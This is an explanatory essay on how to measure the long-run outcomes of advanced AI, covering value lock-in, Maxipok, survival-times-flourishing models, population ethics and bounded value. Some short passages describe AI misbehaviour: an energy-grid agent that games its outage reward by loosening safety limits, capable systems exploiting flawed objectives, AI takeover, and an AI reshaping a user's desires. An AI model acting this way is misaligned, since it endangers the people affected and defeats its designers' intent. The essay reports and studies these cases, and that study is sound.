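# Measuring the Long-Run Outcomes of Advanced AI: Human Options, Welfare, Values and Distribution

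## What does it mean to measure a long-run outcome of advanced AI?

Measuring the long-run outcomes of advanced AI means comparing the lasting futures it could lead to and judging which are better. A future here is a whole course the world could take from now on. A measure, or metric, is a rule that ranks futures or gives them numbers. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such rules. These rules conflict because a future may be comfortable for everyone but leave people little to decide, or offer many choices but go badly for the people in it.

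The question arises because decisions about AI may settle who holds power, and which values prevail, for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill argues this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. He notes that rulers have always died, and that they could neither fix the next generation's values nor build institutions that would reliably serve their aims afterwards. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual task a human can, could remove those limits. Suppose a dominant world power wants to keep a constitution in force. It could train an AGI to enforce the constitution, give that AGI authority over police and military robots, and store copies of it in many places. The AGI would not age, and the power could periodically reload the original to check whether later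 versions had drifted. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

Lock-in is the usual word for an arrangement of power, values or institutions becoming practically permanent. Taken literally, it suggests a state that nobody can leave. MacAskill finds that too narrow, since a ruling group might be able to change course but never do it. He prefers a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under that definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that moment and far fewer possibilities remain likely after it. The definition has no sharp threshold, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable".

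Sceptics reply that the effects of present choices fade over such long spans. The economist Robin Hanson remarks in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is not at issue. That is a fair objection to the word, but a billion years under one arrangement is still long enough for the choice of arrangement to matter. MacAskill guesses that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance (the statistical spread) in how good the future turns out to be, and that most of the reduction will come from something other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. He offers this as a personal view, without a calculation.

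Few people have said what they would want instead. After a July 2025 workshop on civilisation after AGI, the computer scientist David Duvenaud said there was still "basically no plan or positive vision" (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). Any such plan needs some account of what makes one outcome better than another.

### Four uses of a measure

The most ambitious use of measurement is to rank whole futures. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) places them on a scale from zero, which is roughly the value of extinction, to the best future that people could feasibly reach. Nobody will ever observe a whole future, so such a ranking rests mostly on moral argument and guesses about what is possible.

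One can also score the present state of the world by where it is likely to lead. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do this with a quantity they call long-term power. Using a model of the world that gives the probability of each next state, they work out how many goals each person could attain at every later moment. They then combine the results across people, time and possible courses of events, giving later moments less weight. A state in which people can do a great deal today can therefore score badly if it tends to lead to states in which they can do very little. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill applies a similar idea without the mathematics, judging an intermediate society by whether it is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future is.

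Tracking an indicator is a more modest task than measuring a long-run outcome. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an automated, privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They counted potential harm because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. The most common severe problem, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Analysts can repeat this count and watch for a trend, which they can't do with a whole future, but a low rate today is compatible with almost any long-run outcome.

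Engineers can also use a measure as an AI system's objective, the quantity the system works to increase. Heitzig and Potham designed their formula for this purpose. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), includes a small simulation in which a locked door stood between a person and the place that person wanted to reach. A robot trained only to raise the person's power, with no information about the destination, learned in all five runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. However, a grid with one robot and one person is a very simple setting. A flaw in a measure that does no harm in a yearly chart can also do a lot of harm when the measure is an objective, because a capable system will exploit the flaw if doing so raises the number.

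### What people value and what stands in for it

Some things people value for themselves. Welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it, is the usual example. A proxy is a quantity that people track because it tends to go with what matters. Approval ratings for a chatbot are a proxy for whether it helped, and Sharma and colleagues found a place where the two may come apart. In conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower drew a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. (The researchers allow that some people may simply want to defer.)

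The same quantity can be a final aim for one person and a proxy for another. Someone who values freedom in itself will count people's options as part of what makes a future good. Someone who cares only about welfare will count options because people who have them can usually look after themselves, and will stop counting them where that is no longer true. Much of the dispute over measures based on options comes from this difference.

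A proxy tends to stop being a good measure once somebody aims at it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version for AI in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, an agent that knows its environment very well maximises a proxy built from limited information about a designer's true preferences over outcomes. They call the result catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold, set no higher than what an agent with no knowledge would achieve. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true preferences, and that minimum grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about. They argue that this much information is unattainable for realistic tasks.

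Their example is an agent that manages an energy grid's software and earns reward for keeping the number of outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

How far this applies to the real world depends on the assumptions. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, and a second theorem relaxes this only for groups of outcomes that are all equally good. Human preferences are surely more regular. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a crude proxy can still do some good if the agent pursues it with enough restraint. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), pursuing a proxy harder still helps when extreme scores come mainly from real success, but becomes useless and then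 harmful when they come mainly from errors in the proxy. Heitzig and Potham expect their own measure to miss some aspects of power, so their AI system is more likely to choose higher-scoring actions but does not always choose the highest.

### Ranks, sizes and chances

Some measures give only an order, and others give sizes. IEEE's *Measurement Theory* recounts that the psychologist S. S. Stevens drew the standard distinctions between types of scale in 1946. An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring how far apart they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention the Mohs scale of hardness, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. The scratch test doesn't show whether the gap between the third and fourth minerals is as large as the gap between the fourth and fifth.

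On a cardinal scale, the gaps between values have a size. Temperature in Celsius is cardinal, but its zero is arbitrary, so *Measurement and Measurement Theory* rejects statements such as "yesterday was twice as warm as today". The number doubles between 10°C and 20°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50 and 68. Ratios make sense only when zero means none of the quantity being measured, as it does for length.

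The type of scale matters for any arithmetic on the value of futures. Averaging welfare scores requires a cardinal scale, because it treats a fall from 9 to 8 as exactly as bad as a fall from 4 to 3. Describing a future as "10% as good" as the best, as MacAskill does, also requires a meaningful zero.

Nobody knows which future will follow from a decision, so people commonly compare decisions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. MacAskill supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophes such as extinction this century, and that the future would then be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing the 20% risk would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. This calculation also requires more than a ranking of futures, as does working out whether a certain second-best future is better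 than an even chance of the best and the worst. Some measures deliberately depart from expected value. For example, Heitzig and Potham penalize uncertainty, so a gamble between high and low power scores less than the average of the two.

### Four families and four invented futures

Proposed measures fall into four families. A measure of achieved value gives the share of the best achievable future that people reach, so an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future) scores near zero. A welfare measure adds up or averages how well lives go for those who live them. An options measure counts what people could bring about if they chose to, whatever they turn out to want. A distribution measure describes how options, welfare or resources are distributed among people, usually with some inequality aversion, which gives more weight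 to gains for those who have less.

The families overlap. Heitzig and Potham's formula counts options and also protects whoever has the fewest. Work on losing control of AI is also close to the options family. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains control.

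The four futures below, including their numbers, are invented to make the disagreements easier to see, and are not forecasts. Each future contains four people. Welfare runs from 0 to 10 on a scale assumed to be cardinal. Power is the base-2 logarithm of the effective number of goals a person can attain, measured in bits. A person with only one option has 0 bits because there is nothing to choose. Two sure options give 1 bit, and each doubling adds another.

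| Future | Goals each person can attain for sure | Power of each person | Total power | Welfare of each person | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 2 | 1 bit | 4 bits | 9 | 9 |
| Open | 16 | 4 bits | 16 bits | 6 | 6 |
| Concentrated | about 16.8 million for one person, 1 for each of the other three | 24 bits for one, 0 for each of the others | 24 bits | 10 for one, 5 for each of the others | 6.25 |
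| Hazardous | 32 | 5 bits | 20 bits | 3 | 3 |

The order by total power is Concentrated, Hazardous, Open, Guarded. The order by average welfare is Guarded, Concentrated, Open, Hazardous. Guarded moves from last place to first, and Hazardous moves from second place to last, though nothing about the people has changed.

Each row describes a single moment, so it cannot show whether an outcome is locked in. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that similar losses may be temporary in one setting and permanent in another, because different ways to recover remain. They therefore separate how much influence humans have in a given state from the probability that humans will keep or regain it. In Concentrated, the row would be the same whether the person with 24 bits handed over power next year or held it permanently. MacAskill grants that even a world dictator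 could later cede power, although he thinks a dictatorship makes permanent entrenchment more likely.

Entrenchment can also begin with a short period of security. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for only ten years, uses them to make itself secure for another twenty, and uses those to gain forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". An observer in the first year would see a government that was secure for a decade. To recognise that its hold on power would become permanent, the observer would need a model of how each period of security leads to the next, and evidence about why it would remain impossible to reverse the process.

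## How much of the best achievable future would be reached?

The crudest way to score a future against the best achievable one is pass or fail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed such a rule, Maxipok, under which anyone pursuing the good of all should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They note that Bostrom first proposed this priority for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk, and later extended it to anyone acting out of impersonal concern.

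An existential catastrophe can occur without killing anyone. MacAskill and Assadi mention a global totalitarian regime that never ends, and a superintelligent AI that takes power, produces almost nothing of value and keeps some humans alive much as people keep giant pandas. Human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if a morally valuable successor took humanity's place.

These cases differ from ordinary disappointments because the loss of potential is "drastic", a word that needs a numerical threshold. MacAskill and Philip Trammell suggest one in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to a series of essays on improving the future. They keep the scale that runs from extinction at zero to the best feasible future at 100%, and define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They count any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a catastrophe,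 so futures worth 0.2% and 95% of the best both count as OK outcomes under Maxipok.

### Survival multiplied by flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell replace the pass mark with two quantities. Surviving, or S, is the probability of getting through this century without an existential catastrophe. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if that happens, as a share of the best feasible future. The expected value of the long-run future is the chance of survival times its value given survival, plus the chance of catastrophe times its value given catastrophe. The last part is close to zero by definition, which leaves:

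Expected value ≈ S × F

They also assume that nothing people do now changes the odds of surviving later centuries. Those odds then multiply the value of every option by the same factor, so they cancel out when options are compared. And they assume that F is positive, since otherwise a higher chance of survival would make things worse.

MacAskill's illustrative values from the previous section, 80% for survival and 10% for flourishing (F), give a product of 0.08. Certain survival would raise it to 0.10, and so would raising F to 12.5% (0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10). Raising F to 100%, with survival still at 80%, would add 0.72, which is 36 times the 0.02 gained from certain survival.

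That ratio depends heavily on the inputs. It is 9,801 with survival at 99% and flourishing at 1%, but only 1.9 with survival at 65% and flourishing at 50%. Closing the flourishing gap gains more whenever S is higher than F. Someone who puts survival at 10% and flourishing at 50% should reach the opposite conclusion, since closing the survival gap would gain 0.45 and closing the flourishing gap only 0.05. MacAskill and Trammell put the true ratio at around 100, which is a judgment about the inputs and not a result of the model.

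Multiplying average flourishing by average risk can also mislead, because worlds that need saving are probably going badly in other ways. MacAskill and Trammell imagine a world equally likely to be well run or badly run. If well run, it has 19% flourishing and a 2% risk of catastrophe. If badly run, it has 1% flourishing and a 38% risk. The averages are still 10% and 20%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, the world they saved has a 95% chance of being badly run, so its future has an expected value of only 1.9%. Removing all the risk therefore raises expected value by 0.0038, while multiplying the averages would give 0.02. They acknowledge that the correlation could run the other way. If a given amount of computing power can support far more capability than anyone now knows, AI takeover is more likely, but the best uses of computing are also more valuable.

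### Splitting the effect of an action

The same idea can score a single decision. Let b be a baseline action, in which someone simply wastes the time or money they control, and let x be the action under review. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if they do x, and Kx is the expected value of the future if they do x and no catastrophe occurs. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. MacAskill and Assadi divide the gain from x into two parts:

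Gain = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

They call (Px − Pb)Kb the existential impact because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The trajectory impact, Px(Kx − Kb), comes from changing how good the future is if catastrophe never happens.

Their test case is a world in which small terrorist groups could build weapons that kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Without the government, the probability of survival (Pb) is 0.99 and the value of civilisation if it survives (Kb) is set at 1. With the government, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04. A follower of Maxipok would form the government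 anyway, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count. Given that loss, the government would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

The total gain is the same however it is divided between survival and trajectory, but the division depends on which change is counted first. Suppose an action raises survival from 80% to 90% and flourishing from 10% to 20%, for a total gain of 0.10. The formula attributes 0.01 of this to survival and 0.09 to trajectory. An equally valid formula that counts the trajectory change first would attribute 0.02 to survival and 0.08 to trajectory. The 0.01 difference is the part of the gain that requires both improvements.

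Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in a reply to *Against Maxipok*, the forum summary of the paper, that one invented case cannot show how often Maxipok goes wrong. Bostrom had called Maxipok at best a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb isn't true or false, so the right test is whether people who follow it do better than people who follow another rule they might realistically adopt. MacAskill and Assadi test the stronger claim that, whenever the stakes for the long-run future are highest, any action that is near-best overall must also come close to being near-best at reducing existential risk.

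### The Dichotomy thesis

Even the stronger version of Maxipok would hold if there were only two kinds of future. MacAskill and Assadi use "Dichotomy" for the thesis that nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one near zero value and one at some high value, and that nothing people do can produce an outcome in between. If the differences within each cluster are also small, the only thing worth changing is the chance of landing in the better cluster. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad.

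One reason to believe this is that decent societies may improve until they are close to ideal, so any civilisation good enough to reach 1% of the possible value might in time reach 90%. MacAskill and Assadi offer the counterexample of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could refuse to hear moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

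A more careful argument for convergence starts from wealth. Suppose the satisfaction people get from spending on themselves levels off, while the satisfaction they get from spending on moral ends keeps rising at a steady rate. Once they are rich enough, nearly every extra dollar goes to moral ends, even if they care about those ends only slightly. But some selfish wants never level off, such as the wish to live as long as possible, and sincere moral spending could go to building endless temples. In *Convergence and Compromise*, part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. That is weak evidence about people who might be millions of times richer, and the share would be higher if measured against what billionaires spend.

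Better reasoning, with help from AI, might lead people to agree instead. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that people who want to do what is right, whatever it turns out to be, should move towards the same beliefs as they pool their evidence. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many people have that motive. Most people want particular things, and would not hand their decisions to a version of themselves that had reached alien conclusions after a million years of reflection. Agreement would also have to be very exact. Two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If no moral facts settle such questions, it is hard to see why different people should reach the same conclusions after reflection.

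People may not need to agree fully to reach most of the best achievable future. Suppose most people want a pleasant life near home and a small minority wants to fill the universe with happy beings. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. MacAskill once estimated that the future, given survival, would be less than 1% as valuable as it could be, but arguments like this one led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%. But bargaining also encourages threats. If one group spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats to create suffering, and suffering counted a hundred times as much as happiness, the future as a whole would be worse than nothing.

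Dichotomy could also hold without convergence, if the best use of resources were vastly better than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If valorium is more than a thousand times as good as nearly everything else that people are likely to make, a society either makes it or achieves almost nothing by comparison.

The evidence about how intense human experience can get is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But the felt strength of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests that extremes are less extreme than they seem. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between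 ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Few would take the gamble, so few can really believe that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. All of this is weak evidence about minds that evolution did not shape, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

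Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space. If groups that make it hold 30% of all resources, and everyone else produces a thousandth as much value per unit, the future reaches about 30% of the maximum. That figure would rise gradually as their share of resources grew. This seems to be the most damaging objection to Dichotomy, because it works even if some uses of resources are far better than all others. One reply is that with a huge number of groups, the good and bad choices would average out, so most surviving futures would be about equally good and survival would again be what mattered. But the average would stay the same across these futures only if the groups chose independently, and a rule for dividing up space that favoured one sort of group would change it.

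Uncertainty also counts against the view that outcomes fall into two distinct clusters. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of outcomes should give some probability to outcomes in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi note that if the best futures are far better when Dichotomy is true, that possibility could dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. They reject this reasoning because it has no stopping point. A view on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest would be outweighed by one on which it is a hundred thousand times better, and that view by one on which it is ten billion times better.

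A defender of Maxipok could accept all this and still argue that every change short of catastrophe fades with time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this argument would support a different rule, which is to maximise the chance that a civilisation descended from ours survives. That rule would give no reason to prevent an AI takeover, since the AI would be a product of human civilisation. They also think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

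Cotton-Barratt defends a weaker claim than Dichotomy. He suspects that most possible lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise available, and would therefore be existential catastrophes. The Surviving × Flourishing model does not rule this out, because F is an average. An F of 10% could mean that every surviving future is worth 10%, or that about one in ten is nearly ideal and the others are worth 0.2% each, just above MacAskill and Trammell's threshold. In the second case, work to raise F would closely resemble work to prevent catastrophe, and part of the dispute would be about where to set the threshold.

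### A narrow target

The case for a low F comes mainly from *No Easy Eutopia*, another essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill. They call a future a "eutopia" if it is worth at least 90% of the best feasible one, and "mostly great" if it is worth at least 50%. They ask how many futures would be mostly great if people survived but made no serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define how much a future is worth. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction. This makes their conclusion harder to accept than it first sounds. In what they call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, war has ended, and nature has been restored. If this future falls short of mostly great, then a coin toss between extinction and the best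 feasible future would be preferable to it. They admit that this isn't intuitive.

They argue that one mistake can remove most of the future's value, and that the people living with it may never notice. For example, a society might treat enormous numbers of digital minds as property. It might fill the universe with bliss when knowledge and friendship mattered more, or do the reverse. On views that count additional happy lives as a gain, it might keep its population too small. They add that many moral traditions already see the present world as a catastrophe of this kind, though for incompatible reasons.

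They also offer a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected product is about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, so the expected value is around 6.5% of that. One low factor can make the product low even when the others are high. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

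This result comes almost entirely from multiplying the factors. If value were instead the average of the same five factors, the 99.9th percentile would be about 0.87 and the expected future would be worth more than half of that. The conclusion therefore depends on whether moral goods multiply or add. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare value to wellbeing, where severe depression can spoil a life that is going well in every other respect. The comparison is fair for some goods, but it is less convincing for a civilisation spread over many places, where a mistake in one place may leave the others untouched.

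A narrow target can still be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Hardly any arrangement of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. So the low estimate of F requires both that few futures are near the best and that people will mostly fail to steer towards them.

### Whether anyone can raise the score

A large gap is worth working on only if someone knows how to close it. MacAskill and Trammell say that if their case for working on flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would produce. Most people already want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but few want to correct the moral mistakes of a distant civilisation. Some would resist the remedy, for example if it meant giving welfare rights to AI systems they would prefer to own. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment, but rules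 for space or digital minds need governments to agree. Work on flourishing may also come too late. In August 2025, MacAskill and Trammell thought it looked comparatively better if AGI was at least three years away.

They guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel, leaving the difference in scale. But if the work were 100 times less tractable and only 10 times more neglected, a hundredfold advantage in scale would shrink to a tenfold one. Their best evidence that the work could be more tractable than it looks is AI safety, a field they once thought nearly hopeless that now has dozens of organisations.

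One commenter on *Against Maxipok* says that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which decision-making process, to make permanent. Another commenter, Cotton-Barratt, says that before giving up Maxipok he would want more than a demonstration that better actions exist. He would want practical guidance for finding them, and an argument that people who looked for them would do better than people who followed the simpler rule. MacAskill and Assadi propose some actions, such as expiry clauses in major treaties and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, but they don't estimate the effect of any of them.

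### A share of what?

All these calculations need input numbers that nobody can supply without a theory of value. MacAskill writes that people should act as if they have "almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like", which leaves the 100% mark undefined. Using gambles to define the scale also requires that any two futures can be compared, which is false on some moral views.

The views that do give numbers differ widely. Moorhouse and MacAskill score common-sense utopia at 0.8 on a view where value has a ceiling and at 0.0001 on a view where it has none. An average across views depends on how a unit of value on one view is compared with a unit on another. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a cautious plan, which has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, and a bold plan, which has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Either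 plan can come out far better, depending on how the units are matched.

The four invented futures are a small example of the same dependence. The table gives each one's share of the best achievable future under three assumptions about value. If value is average welfare, the best achievable future has a value of 10. If value is total power, the best is 96 bits, or 24 bits for each of the four people. If value is total welfare, the best is 100,000, from a world of 10,000 people with a welfare of 10 each.

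| Future | Share by average welfare | Share by total power | Share by total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 90% | 4% | 0.036% |
| Open | 60% | 17% | 0.024% |
| Concentrated | 62.5% | 25% | 0.025% |
| Hazardous | 30% | 21% | 0.012% |

Guarded is on the threshold of eutopia by average welfare but comes last by total power. By total welfare, all four futures are within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If they were permanent, all four would therefore count as existential catastrophes under MacAskill and Trammell's cutoff, including the one in which everybody has a welfare of 9 out of 10.

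## How should welfare be added up?

A welfare measure needs an account of what makes a life go well and a rule for combining many lives, and philosophers disagree about both. For example, based on the same four lives, Guarded scored 90% of the best achievable future by average welfare but 0.036% by total welfare.

### What makes a life go well

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three main accounts of welfare. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are pleasant. According to the desire account, or preference-satisfactionism, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theories also count goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Today the three accounts mostly have the same practical implications, because money, education and health make people better off on all of them.

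Theories of welfare could disagree sharply about a life arranged by AI. Suppose an AI system picks a man's job, supplies him with friends, most of them other AI systems, and fixes every problem before he notices it. He is cheerful nearly all the time. A hedonist might give him 9 out of 10. An objective-list theorist might give him 4, because he has achieved little and it is doubtful that most of his friends are real friends. His score under a desire theory depends on what he wants. If he has always wanted to run his own life, his score is low. But if the system has gradually taught him to want whatever it provides, he scores 10 under the simplest desire theory. A desire theorist can avoid that result by counting only the desires the man would keep if he knew how he had acquired them, but then someone has to work out which desires those are.

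Desires are also hard to compare between different kinds of mind. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a being that would much rather have a wonderful new kind of life than the best human life today. The new life might satisfy it enormously, or a human life might satisfy it very little. Its choices would be the same in both cases, so we can't use them to work out how much welfare to add to the total.

### Three rules and a worked case

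Even if everyone agreed on the scores, we would still need a rule for ranking outcomes that contain different numbers of people. Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys these rules. Let n be the number of people who ever live, w their average lifetime welfare, and c a fixed "critical level". A welfare of zero is the point at which a life becomes worth living.

Total welfare = n × w

Average welfare = w

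Critical-level welfare = n × (w − c)

Under the last rule, adding a person improves the world only if that person's welfare is above c. The table compares a population of 10 billion people at level 8 with one of 100 billion people at level 1, with the critical level c set to 2.

| Rule | 10 billion people at level 8 | 100 billion people at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total (billions of units) | 80 | 100 |
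| Average | 8 | 1 |
| Critical-level (billions of units) | 60 | −100 |

The larger population is better by the total rule and worse by the other two. The rules cannot give conflicting rankings of this kind for the four invented futures, because each contains four people. If Hazardous instead had 13 people at level 3, its total welfare would be 39, more than Guarded's 36, but its average would still be the lowest of the four.

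The main objection to the total rule is that it implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population, however well off, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. Parfit pictured such lives as consisting of Muzak and potatoes. The 10 billion people at level 8 have a total welfare of 80 billion, so a population at level 0.01 would be better if it had more than 8 trillion members. Greaves reports that some philosophers accept the conclusion and attribute the feeling of repugnance to bias.

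Averaging avoids this but has an implication that seems at least as bad. Adding 100 billion people at level 1 to the 10 billion at level 8 would lower the average to about 1.6. Adding one billion people at level −5, whose lives are worse than nothing, would lower it only to about 6.8. The average rule therefore implies that creating the billion miserable people is better than creating the 100 billion whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion.

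A positive critical level also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. With c at 2, adding the 100 billion people at level 1 changes the score by −100 billion, while adding the billion people at −5 changes it by only −7 billion. The rule also implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, since just over 6 trillion people at level 2.01 would be better than 10 billion at level 8. Raising the critical level makes that easier to accept, because the lives just above it are then fairly good. But it also makes more lives worth living count as a loss, which makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse.

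Some people think that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that "we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". This view is hard to turn into a ranking. If adding a person at welfare level 5 leaves the world as good as before, and so does adding the same person at level 100, then the two resulting worlds must be equally good, but the second is clearly better. Counting only people who are alive now would make a future of bliss and a future of torment equally good if everyone in them was yet to be born, so that approach is useless for comparing long-run outcomes.

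Greaves argues that impossibility theorems explain these failures. Several philosophers have proved such theorems, each of which lists conditions that seem hard to deny and shows that no ranking can satisfy them all. Every list includes avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it. Someone who accepts that conclusion can therefore keep the total rule and all the other conditions, which is a serious point in the rule's favour.

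### Putting a ceiling on the total

The total rule also makes very large futures dominate every decision. Common-sense utopia has a hundred billion happy and free people. MacAskill and Assadi share the ordinary intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guarantee of common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Under the total rule, the gamble is worth taking if the better future contains more than a thousand times as much welfare. According to Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a future that large is at least physically conceivable.

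A bounded total would block the swap. Its formula is:

V = f(sum of welfare)

The function f always rises as welfare is added, but never passes a fixed ceiling. One example is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises steeply at first, then levels off towards 1. Suppose common-sense utopia contains one unit of welfare and a galactic civilisation contains a million. With tanh as f, their values are about 0.76 and just under 1. A 0.1% chance of the galactic civilisation is then worth about 0.001, far less than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. If value were instead proportional to welfare, the same chance would be worth 1,000 units, and the guarantee only one. The ceiling therefore greatly reduces the stakes of expanding across space, and makes it more important to secure a good future of modest size.

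But this depends on whose welfare the sum includes. If it covers the whole universe, and the universe contains enormous numbers of aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly. A short stretch of a curve is almost straight, so over that small range the bounded rule would behave much like the ordinary total. Counting the whole universe would also make the value of a new life depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Applying the ceiling only to the difference that humanity makes avoids the first result, but such a rule can favour one gamble over another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall value.

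Anyone who puts a ceiling on how good a future can be must also decide whether there is a floor on how bad it can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense infernotopia", in which the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. A version with ten times as many victims seems many times worse, perhaps ten times, and it could always be made worse again, which suggests that there is no floor. But if the best futures have a ceiling close to common-sense utopia and the worst have no floor, a tiny chance of the worst can outweigh everything else. On that view, with about 10²² star systems within reach, human survival would be bad in expectation if the chance that someone would fill them all with suffering were more than roughly one in 10²².

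The result also depends on when bads are subtracted from goods. One method subtracts them first and then applies f. A million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery would then cancel out, and adding a single common-sense utopia would make the whole future "mostly great". The other method applies a ceiling to the goods and a separate function to the bads before combining them. One star system of misery could then spoil a universe otherwise full of joy. Both results are hard to accept, and it is hard to see how to avoid both while keeping a low ceiling.

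### The saturation view

MacAskill has developed another kind of bounded value with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, and published a first draft as Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). The draft starts from what he calls the monoculture problem. If engineers can build and copy digital minds, they would get the most welfare from fixed resources by finding the most efficient happy life and copying it as many times as possible. MacAskill thinks a world of varied excellent lives would be better.

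Almost every standard rule implies the opposite. If everyone in a world of varied lives were raised to the welfare of the best-off person, this must be an improvement, since everyone else would gain and nobody would lose. A world containing the same number of identical copies of the best-off person would have the same welfare scores as this improved world, so any rule based only on scores must rank the two as equal. Such a rule must therefore rank the world of copies above the original varied world.

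On the saturation view, a life or experience adds less value when many similar ones exist. MacAskill compares the possible types of experience to a colour wheel of unlit lights. Each happy experience powers the lights at and near its own point on the wheel, but the lights have a maximum brightness, so further similar experiences add less and less. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences across the wheel, minus a corresponding total for bad ones.

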